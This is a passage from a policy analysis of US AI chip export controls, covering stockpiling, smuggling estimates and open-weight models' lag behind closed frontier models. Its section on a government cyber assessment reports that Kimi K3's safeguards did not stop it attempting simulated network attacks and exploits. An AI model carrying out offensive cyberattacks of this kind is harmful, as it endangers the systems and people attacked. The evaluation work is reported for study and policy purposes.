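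It is especially uncertain how much HBM China would normally have bought. China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half of 2024, but that period already included some stockpiling. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung directly supplied China with a total of 11.4 million stacks (finished units) of HBM. Of these, 7 million arrived in a final rush, which AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* values at more than $1 billion.

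Estimates of how long the rush lasted differ. Patel and colleagues first place the 7 million stacks in the month between the rule's release and the deadline, then refer to "that one quarter". According to Asia Economy's *Chinese Huawei Secures 2 Million TSMC AI Chips Through Paper Company*, a March 2025 CSIS study found that Huawei bought most of its HBM between August and December. The table shows how much the timing matters if Samsung delivered the other 4.4 million stacks evenly over the rest of 2024, with s measured over the whole five-month lead time.

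| When the 7 million stacks arrived | Normal monthly purchases | s | Predicted binding date |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to December | 0.63 million | 2.2 | July 2025 |
| October to December | 0.49 million | 3.3 | December 2025 |
| December only | 0.40 million | 4.3 | May 2026 |

If some of the 4.4 million stacks arrived before 2024, the normal rate was lower and s was higher. Even the lowest value of s is well above the estimates for Huawei in 2020, and supply probably explains much of the difference. TSMC was making advanced chips for many customers, and only chips already in production by May 15 could ship during the final four months. Samsung had struggled to sell its memory to Western AI chip companies, so it had memory to spare and a strong reason to sell to China.

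In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year. Sources told CSIS that Huawei thought its own stock was enough for a year of production (TrendForce). Both estimates are close to the middle row of the table. This is only a weak test of the formula, because the first estimate is a forecast by the same analysts who estimated the number of stacks.

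Growing demand would bring the date forward. Patel and colleagues estimate Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend AI processors in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, with a larger share of the more advanced 910C. If China's need for memory doubled when the rule took effect, the middle row's date would move from December to June 2025. Supplies from other sources would push the date back. Patel and colleagues count about 1.6 million memory stacks that reached China through other suppliers and methods, including shipments of nonworking chips with usable memory attached.

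### Stored parts in Huawei's AI processors

An Ascend processor needs both HBM and a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations. Many of Huawei's recent dies came from TSMC, but not from the 2020 stockpile. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies through later production that violated US controls. CSIS put the number at 2 million and traced the orders to a shell company. A TSMC die in a recent Ascend is therefore poor evidence that Huawei saved it from before the cutoff.

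Other products provide clearer evidence of chips saved from 2020. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* describes a teardown that found a TSMC-made processor packaged in the last week of August 2020, about two weeks before shipments ended.

The memory stockpile was much more important for AI. Patel and colleagues calculate that China's 13 million stacks from all sources could supply 1.6 million 910Cs, at about eight stacks each. At that rate, the 7 million stacks from Samsung's final rush were enough for about 860,000 910Cs, more than all the Ascends they expected Huawei to ship in 2025.

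Their account also implies that the rule was already limiting Huawei's production in 2025. They estimate that Huawei could have made 1,175,000 Ascends that year with enough memory for all its dies, but was on course to make 805,000. As with phones, the shortage would have begun before the stockpile ran out.

However, the 653,000 910Cs in the 2025 forecast would need only about 5.3 million memory stacks, well under half of the 13 million. Older Ascends and other Chinese AI chips would have used some of the rest, and other companies may have held their own reserves. But if Huawei could have bought those reserves, memory would have limited its production less than Patel and colleagues suggest.

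They forecast a much larger effect for 2026. With foreign HBM used up and none smuggled in, they expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million with unlimited memory. If that forecast was roughly right, stockpiling postponed most of the rule's effect by about a year.

How long the shortage lasts then depends partly on the other stockpile, of chipmaking tools. Patel and colleagues believe that once CXMT has the equipment to convert its production lines, it could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of its capacity. Some of the tools China bought in 2024 could therefore help it replace the memory it can no longer import.

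## Estimates of smuggling, overseas access and redesigned chips

A buyer may find other ways to get computing power before its stockpile runs out. Since October 2022, Chinese companies have bought chips that Nvidia redesigned to fall outside the US limits, bought chips through subsidiaries abroad, rented computing power in other countries and paid smugglers. The US government took about a year to stop sales of the earliest redesigned chips and four years to restrict rented computing, and smuggling continues.

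Most rows of the table measure time from October 21, 2022, when the first chip controls began. The H20 row starts from October 23, 2023, when the revised controls began to apply to Nvidia. The row for foreign subsidiaries starts from May 13, 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

| Workaround | Time to first known use | Volume reached | Time until the government closed it |
|---|---|---|---|
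| A800 chip | 2 to 3 weeks | Unknown | 12 months |
| H800 chip | About 5 months | Unknown | 12 months |
| H20 chip | At least 10 weeks | About 1.45 million chips | 18 months, then reopened 3 months later |
| Foreign subsidiaries | Unknown | Unknown | 12.5 months |
| Rented computing | None (already legal) | Unknown | 49 months |
| Smuggling | 7 months for an early alleged scheme, about 15 for large operations | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 | Still open |

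### The A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule covered an AI chip only if it combined high processing performance with fast connections to other chips. By early November 2022, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with slower connections but the same processing performance. It later made the same change to the H100 to create the H800. The think tank IFP says the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the government blocked it, so sales must have begun around March 2023.

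Nvidia could move this quickly because it was limiting chips it already made and because it had some warning. The A800 came about ten weeks after the government's letter of August 26, 2022.

Slower connections hamper training because thousands of chips have to keep exchanging results and may sit idle while they wait. But good software can make up for much of the delay. IFP reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s. Those models surprised many US policymakers in early 2025, more than a year after legal sales of the H800 ended.

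BIS took almost a year to respond to the A800. Its October 2023 rule dropped connection speed as a criterion, which brought both the A800 and the H800 under control. Until then, the 2022 rule had probably changed which chips Chinese companies bought more than how much computing power they could get.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had much lower processing performance but very fast memory. This makes it poor for training but good for inference, which means running a trained model. A model reads its weights from memory repeatedly as it writes an answer, so memory speed often limits how fast it can write. IFP estimates that the H20 is 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference.

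Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, says in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips before the United States restricted them in April 2025. That comes to around 1.45 million chips at about $12,300 each, the price implied by an order that IFP describes.

Epoch converts those imports to about 220,000 H100-equivalents because it compares chips by processing speed. If IFP's 20 percent figure held for every use, the same chips could do as much inference as 1.7 million H100s. The H20 was therefore a small gap in the controls or a very large one, depending on what Chinese developers needed it for. Inference was becoming more important because new models used more computing on each answer and developers were using inference to generate training data.

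IFP estimated that roughly one million H20s were already in China, and said that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered another 1.3 million by April 2025 for more than $16 billion. It urged BIS to send Nvidia a letter stopping the order. IFP argued that BIS needed no new rule, because existing rules banned using these chips in Chinese supercomputers. To stay under the supercomputer limit, the buyers would have had to spread the order across about 500 data centers.

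Nvidia disclosed shortly afterward that the government had restricted the H20 on these grounds. If IFP read the rules correctly, BIS could have acted against large H20 clusters at any time since the chip went on sale, and most of the delay was the time it took to decide to act. The restriction stopped much of the order, but the gap between IFP's one million and the 1.45 million implied by Epoch's figure suggests that some of it may have been delivered.

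The restriction lasted about three months. In July 2025, Nvidia said the US government had assured it of licenses (Fortune, 2025). But Epoch notes that China then restricted H20 imports, and sales did not resume.

President Trump went further that December, allowing Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a 25 percent surcharge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, which the government had restricted in 2022, and faster memory. Tom's Hardware describes it as roughly six times more powerful than the H20.

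Nvidia seems to have delivered very few H200 chips to China. It had sold none as of late February, according to the top US export enforcer (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). By May, the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) attributes the lack of deliveries to Beijing's security concerns and to export rules.

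BIS approved the export of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to license records that a House committee released in November 2026 and Inquisitr reported in *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). BIS granted the licenses between December 2025 and May 2026, and the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia's November 17 outlook still assumed no revenue from data center computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

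Beijing seems to limit Chinese purchases of the H200 more than Washington does. That limit is fragile from the US point of view, because sellers could start shipping without another BIS review if China changed its policy while the licenses were still valid. If most of the approved chips are H200s, they represent more computing power than Epoch's median estimate of the total smuggled into China through 2025.

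### Purchases by foreign subsidiaries

BIS's guidance of May 31, 2026, treated the license requirement for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries as continuously in force since November 2023, ending more than a year of doubt. Distributors had reason to be unsure, because BIS had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule without restoring the old wording. Some Trump administration officials privately thought BIS had created the gap by accident, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

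The guidance itself took very little time. An anonymous memo called "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington on May 29, and BIS published its answer two days later, on a Sunday. If the memo prompted the guidance, most of the 383-day delay was time in which nobody senior had treated the question as urgent. (Tech Times puts the gap at nearly 18 months, which doesn't fit its own dates of May 2025 and May 2026.)

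The number of chips that got past the controls is much less clear. Tech Times says that Chinese companies set up subsidiaries in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, which then bought advanced chips, but it gives no quantities. Among other things, officials disagreed about whether sellers had shipped Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, to such buyers without licenses.

The legal answer matters mainly because it determines whether BIS can punish the sellers. If the license requirement always applied, unlicensed sales were violations, although a seller could argue that BIS had caused the confusion. If the requirement lapsed, the sales were legal.

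Another gap is that sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries inside the United States are not exports. In a letter of November 12, 2026, senators asked the Commerce Department to address this gap, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

### Rented computing and Megaspeed

Renting chips abroad was an immediate workaround because it was already legal when the chip controls began. A Chinese company with a contract at a foreign data center could keep using it. The government allowed this for 49 months, until the November 2026 rule.

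The total volume is unknown. Epoch's estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, so it excludes computing power that Chinese companies rented elsewhere. It is therefore too low as a measure of all the restricted computing power available to Chinese developers.

Renting can be hard to tell from smuggling, as the case of the Singapore company Megaspeed shows. Epoch cites press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's staff cataloged about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centers. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, most of them apparently Blackwells.

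According to Crypto News Navigator, a weaker source, Megaspeed rented capacity to Alibaba at many of its sites. The rentals would have been legal at the time, but shipping the same chips to China without a license would not have been. A company could therefore buy chips for a legal rental business and later divert some of them, and its purchase records would look the same as if it had diverted none.

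Officials have disclosed little beyond the June 2025 inspection, which the Department of Justice (2026) says US agents carried out with Singaporean officers. Neither the Justice Department nor the Commerce Department has announced charges.

The rest is allegation. The missing chips may have gone to China, but some could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit. An October 2025 letter published by Senator Cotton's office cites a report that US officials found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. The company might have been slow to install them or might have planned to send them elsewhere. Epoch allows for this uncertainty by assuming that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 reached China.

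The letter calls Megaspeed a spin-off of a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. If a Chinese parent still controlled Megaspeed, its purchases needed a license even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

The reason the government took so long to act is also uncertain. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) reports an allegation that Commerce paused its inquiry in 2025 at the Justice Department's request. Singapore, which asked for US help in September 2025, says it received "limited information or assistance."

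Nvidia decided in June 2025 to stop selling to Megaspeed, but deliveries may have continued. Crypto News Navigator reports that another batch of Blackwells arrived late that year. According to Epoch, Megaspeed reportedly also bought from Aivres, a server maker, so it would have had another source if Nvidia refused to sell.

### When smuggling began

Large-scale smuggling seems to have started more than a year after the first controls. Gregory Allen, in written testimony to a House committee, says there is no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. Industry sources told him that large operations were under way by early 2024. By the middle of that year, journalists at The Information had spoken to participants in eight smuggling networks. A criminal complaint described by The Daily Signal alleges that three people began planning earlier, in May 2023, to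 send restricted chips to China through Thailand, and later tried to order 750 servers for about $170 million.

The October 2023 rule may explain much of this timing. Before it, Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, so they had little reason to pay a smuggler's markup for an H100. A Department of Justice complaint (2025) alleges that another conspiracy began on November 1, 2023, about two weeks after BIS released the rule. Nvidia was also making many more H100s by then, so there were more for smugglers to buy.

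### Epoch's estimate

Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the AI computing power in China. Epoch combined two estimates to get this figure, one based on chips that left legitimate supply chains and the other on sales inside China.

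For the supply-chain estimate, Epoch collected allegations from indictments and press investigations covering 2024 and 2025. They total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90 percent of which come from two cases. The larger, at 141,000, involves people linked to the server maker Super Micro. The indictment alleges $2.5 billion in server sales to a front company and that most of the servers went to China, but it specifies only $510 million in servers that arrived there in April and May 2025. The second case, Megaspeed, accounts for 111,000.

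Epoch then corrects for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and for undetected smuggling. As a rough calculation, if three-quarters of the alleged Super Micro total and half of the alleged Megaspeed total reached China (the midpoints of Epoch's assumptions), adding the smaller cases gives about 191,000. Multiplying by 80 percent, Epoch's median for the accuracy of the reports, reduces this to about 153,000. The total is that number divided by the share of smuggling that has been detected, so it depends heavily on the estimate of that share.

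| Share of smuggling detected | Estimated total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.5 million |
| 25 percent | 610,000 |
| 60 percent | 255,000 |
| 80 percent | 190,000 |

This is close to Epoch's own result for this method, a median of about 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Almost all the width comes from the detection rate, and there is little direct evidence for it. Epoch's median of about 25 percent draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It chose a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace earlier shipments. (Epoch gives the range of detection rates as 10 to 80 percent in its main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note.)

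The estimate based on sales in China multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the lowest values gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the highest gives 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, but the gap is wide because multiplying two uncertain numbers makes the result more uncertain. Epoch then adds chips that never pass through such sellers. The resulting median estimate through 2025 is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

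Averaging the two estimates gives a narrower range than either has alone. The narrower range is justified to the extent that the estimates' errors are independent, because independent errors often offset each other. But both estimates include some of the same cases and rely partly on the same kind of investigative reporting, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat larger than the published range.

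Trade statistics provide a partial check on smuggling estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. At the Super Micro case's ratio of dollars to computing power, the $3.2 billion difference would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggling isn't the only possible cause, since countries often record goods differently when they are shipped through a third place such as Hong Kong. The gap makes very low estimates of smuggling harder to believe, but it isn't enough to determine whether the total is nearer 500,000 or 1.5 million.

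### The earlier CNAS estimate

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS simulated small purchases through shell companies and larger ones through cloud providers acting as fronts, using reported cases to set the likely number and size of orders.

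CNAS also looked for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings. The stock figures that some sellers gave implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS warns that these data are patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers might exaggerate their stock, and several might advertise the same chips.

The CNAS and Epoch medians are closer than they look, because CNAS counts chips from one year and Epoch counts computing power over two years. For 2024 alone, Epoch's median is 169,000 chips. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents, with medians of 103,000 for CNAS and 159,000 for Epoch, mainly because Epoch assumes more of the chips were H100s or H200s and fewer were older A100s.

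This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch took the structure and several of the numbers for its model of sales in China from CNAS. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk also started from the CNAS figure to produce a third estimate, a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. If CNAS misjudged a typical seller's volume, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

Newer chips also put more computing power into each shipment. Epoch estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds, from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, and that their total computing power tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, because about half of the chips in 2025 were Blackwells. More computing power could therefore get through each year even if customs officers stopped a larger share of shipments.

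### How fast each route works

A lawful redesign takes weeks if the chipmaker only has to limit an existing product, and longer if it has to change more. It depends on one company having the engineers, the factory orders and the wish to keep its Chinese customers. The company can then sell the chip openly and in very large numbers. But the government can easily find a redesigned chip and can end its sale with a single rule or letter.

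Renting can be even quicker, because the chips are already installed. The customer needs a provider with free capacity and a way to move its data. Expanding rented capacity quickly is harder, because it requires new data centers.

Smuggling takes longest to reach a large scale because buyers and sellers have to find intermediaries they trust, arrange payment and accept that some shipments will fail. Buyers also pay more. One reported order of 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 per chip including the servers. But regulators can't close a market with dozens of sellers through a single decision, and a buyer whose supplier is arrested can look for another.

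These routes also replace one another. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion in AI chips in the roughly three months after the United States restricted the H20. Epoch converts those sales to roughly 44,000 H100-equivalents, or about 15,000 a month. Legal H20 imports had averaged about the same monthly amount, if they were spread over the 15 months from January 2024.

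Some of that smuggling would have happened anyway, and the smuggled chips were worse value for inference. Still, in raw processing power, the reported black market alone was about as large as the legal trade the government had just stopped. In the binding-date formula, w, the supply that gets through workarounds, can therefore rise when a control takes effect, because buyers who lose a legal source have more reason to pay for an illegal one. Epoch notes that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the United States lifted the H20 restriction that July, though it is unclear whether demand recovered after China blocked the imports.

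## Tests of how soon other models catch up

Open-weight models have recently taken three to ten months to match the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's servers. This replication lag limits the effect of controls on models, including the June 2026 order on two Anthropic models, because they can restrict a capability only until anyone can download an equivalent model.

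The lag depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists four of the estimates in the table. Another comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The other two come from a comparison of 17 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

| What the tests cover | Date of estimate | Lag of open-weight models, in months | Source |
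|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, 2023 to 2025 | October 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| General ability, early 2026 | May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Nine public benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 4 to 6 | 17-benchmark comparison |
| Eight private benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 8 to 10 | 17-benchmark comparison |
| Cyber capabilities | July 2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 | Epoch AI |
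| Cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

### Counting the months

The simplest method takes an open-weight model's score, finds the first closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the time between the two releases:

lag = open model's release date − date a closed model first reached its score

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this to the 23 open-weight models that had beaten every open model before them. The lag ranged from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was the best open model in June 2026, and it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months.

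Epoch AI measures general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that the index estimates one ability, C, for each model, and a difficulty, b, and slope, a, for each benchmark. In its standard form, this kind of statistical model predicts:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − b)))

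A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. A steeper slope means the benchmark separates similar models more clearly. Because Epoch fits all the scores together, it can compare models that took different tests.

Data from Epoch AI provide an example:

| Model | Access | Release date | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | Aug. 7, 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | Nov. 18, 2025 | 153.5 |
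| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | Apr. 20, 2026 | 151.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to score above Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, came out 153 days before it, a lag of 5.0 months. Counted from GPT-5, the last leading closed model that Kimi K2.6 beat, the lag is 8.4 months.

The difference arises because scores rise in jumps when developers release new models. A closed developer probably passed 151.6 between August and November 2025, but outsiders can't tell when. scaling01 prefers to draw smooth trend lines through both groups' scores and measure the distance between the lines. The result then depends less on individual release dates, though this method can hide a sudden change in the pace of progress.

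### General ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI calculated that open-weight models lagged the best models by an average of 3.5 months, which it reported as three, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Individual lags varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model of its time.

For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28. It then looked for the last day on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that open model. To test this, Epoch resampled its benchmark scores many times and recalculated both models' abilities. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model had the higher ability in at least 5 percent of the samples.

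The average was four months under that rule, but six if the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's. That two-month difference is larger than the rise since October, from three months to four. Epoch also changed its procedure between those two estimates, so the rise is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

The comparison of 17 benchmarks set a series of score thresholds for each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. It then measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later.

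This produced about 110 measurements, which suggest that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Some benchmarks lacked scores for important models, so the researchers had to judge which measurements to accept. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgments, and the researchers overruled some of them. Some of the older scores came from the models' own developers.

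Frontier capabilities take longer to reach ordinary hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Once such a card can run a model with a given capability, chip controls do little to keep that capability from individual users.

### Cyber capabilities

Tests of a specific dangerous ability are more useful for controls on models than a general average. AISI gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

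AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap appears to have narrowed. AISI warns that this does not predict how soon an open model will match Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, whose cyber capabilities jumped in April 2026.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses a version of Epoch's index limited to cybersecurity. The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report similar scores for closed models in *The Epoch Brief*: 157 for GPT-5.4 in March, then 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview in April. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

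Epoch seems to have measured the six-to-seven-month lag up to its comparison in October rather than to when GLM-5.3 first appeared. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) dates Z.ai's announcement of the model to August 14, 5.3 months after GPT-5.4 and 3.7 months after GPT-5.5. When Epoch published its result on October 16, the gaps were 7.4 and 5.8 months.

The right end date depends on whose access matters. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai had the model by August but delayed releasing the weights while it finished safety work. A government worried about Chinese developers should count to August or earlier, while one worried about criminals should count to the day they could download the weights.

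### The Kimi K3 assessment

In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published the results on July 23, a week after Moonshot announced the model and before the planned release of its weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. It gets partial credit for steps such as crashing the program, and the hardest step is running arbitrary code on the target. The other test, "The Last Ones," simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

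| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws that led to full code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the two best |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, which scored 24.4 percent on ExploitBench and on average reached step 11 of the network attack. Shen (2026) notes in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the US models that averaged 76.2 percent were unnamed.

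The assessment doesn't convert these scores into months, and the lag would depend on what counts as a match. In earlier tests by AISI, GPT-5.5 completed the network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 completed it once, and Moonshot announced the model 12 weeks after GPT-5.5 came out. Kimi K3 was therefore about three months behind GPT-5.5 if one complete attack counts as a match, but it had not caught up if a match requires full code execution on ExploitBench.

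Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) caution in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the evaluators switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models. Woodward and Rogoyski also caution that Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is less certain than the others because the evaluators based it on ExploitBench alone.

The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones. It had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attack. The evaluators gave the model its initial access and did not penalize it for setting off alarms. Still, Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later released the weights.

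### Why the estimates differ

Developers can see the questions in public tests and train their models on similar tasks, sometimes without meaning to, which probably explains much of the gap between the public and private results. Epoch also thinks this makes its four-month estimate too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests.

Private tests may somewhat overstate the lag. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty setup can lower a model's score unnoticed. But the lag on ordinary work could still be longer than these tests suggest, because leading closed developers have more customers and more varied data to learn from.

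The measured gap also depends on the choice of benchmarks. scaling01 put Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on a popular index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Tests of agents and of short coding tasks make up 58 percent of that index. On a preliminary version of the ECI, Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks made the model look stronger still, but the list had no tests of cyber, biological or chemical abilities.

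Release dates also don't show how long a developer has had a model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4's release came 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. Adding that time to DeepSeek-V2's 14 months gives about 21 months between OpenAI finishing GPT-4's training and DeepSeek releasing a model that matched it. DeepSeek must also have finished its model before releasing it, so the lag between the two developers was somewhat shorter.

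Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Counting other models' catch-up time from the announcement leaves out those weeks, which may be the best time for a government to prepare a control. A model can also improve without a new name or release date. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview could complete a second simulated attack that no model had completed before.

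The most serious problem is that open models haven't yet matched the newest closed models, so the full lag for those models is unknown. Suppose closed developers reach five levels of ability. Open models match the first four after 3, 4, 4 and 5 months, but still haven't matched the fifth after 9 months. The average lag for the first four is 4 months. Including the fifth raises the average to at least 5 months, and that minimum will keep rising until an open model catches up.

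In mid-October, more than six months after Mythos Preview's announcement, GLM-5.3 was still five points behind it on Epoch's cyber index. In July, scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview's estimated general ability in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. That is about twice Kimi K3's lag on the same index. The projection assumes that past trends continue, so a single strong release could prove it wrong.

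The forecast is more relevant than the averages to a control on a new model, because the control protects abilities that nobody else has matched yet. The averages are still a useful record of how quickly open developers caught up with earlier models.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Open-weight and Chinese models only partly overlap. Alibaba has kept some of its Qwen models closed, and OpenAI, Google and Meta have released open weights. A control aimed at China may therefore do nothing about an American open model, which is available to everyone, including Chinese users.

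Chinese models and open models currently have nearly the same lag. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 came out on the same day in April 2026, and Kimi scored slightly higher on Epoch's index. Limiting the 17-benchmark comparison to Chinese open models hardly changed the results from July 2024 onward. Before then, the Chinese lag was noticeably longer because the best open models were often American or European.

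The open-weight lag could change quickly. It would grow if Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, even though China's own lag would stay the same. Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.3 had that effect for a time. A strong American open model would shorten the open-weight lag immediately and give Chinese developers something new to build on.

Government tests also find a gap between Chinese and leading US models. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but it trailed the US leaders. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber capabilities of any open model at its release but was "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models."

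### How developers catch up

Copying a model used to take longer than it does now. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and Meta released OPT-175B, an open-weight model of the same size, 23 months later. According to Epoch's data, Meta used about 40 percent more computing power than OpenAI did. This example compares the models' sizes, not their test scores, so it is only a rough guide to how long replication took.

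Cloutier and colleagues think catching up now follows a cycle. One developer jumps ahead with a new method, then others work out the method, reproduce it and close the gap. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which started a wave of models that reason at length before answering. They took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the analysts treat as the start of the next wave, of models that work as agents. The analysts conclude that the catch-up time has roughly halved with each wave.

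That conclusion and the 17-benchmark comparison, which found that the gap has grown since January 2025, could both be right because they measure different things. Cloutier and colleagues time how long open models take to match the first closed model of each wave, while the 17-benchmark comparison includes every later advance. Open models could be getting faster at matching that first model while closed developers move further ahead. The halving is based on only three waves, though, and on benchmarks that the analysts chose partly by taste.

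One way a developer can catch up is distillation, in which it sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's work. Either way, the developer does not have to find good answers by trial and error.

Anthropic says it has traced distillation attempts to Chinese developers, according to scaling01, but nobody outside those companies knows how much distillation helped. Chinese models began improving faster than US ones on the Artificial Analysis index between August and October 2025. An increase in distillation could explain this, but so could more training on the skills that the index measures. Catching up may also be easier than leading, because the leaders have already found what works.

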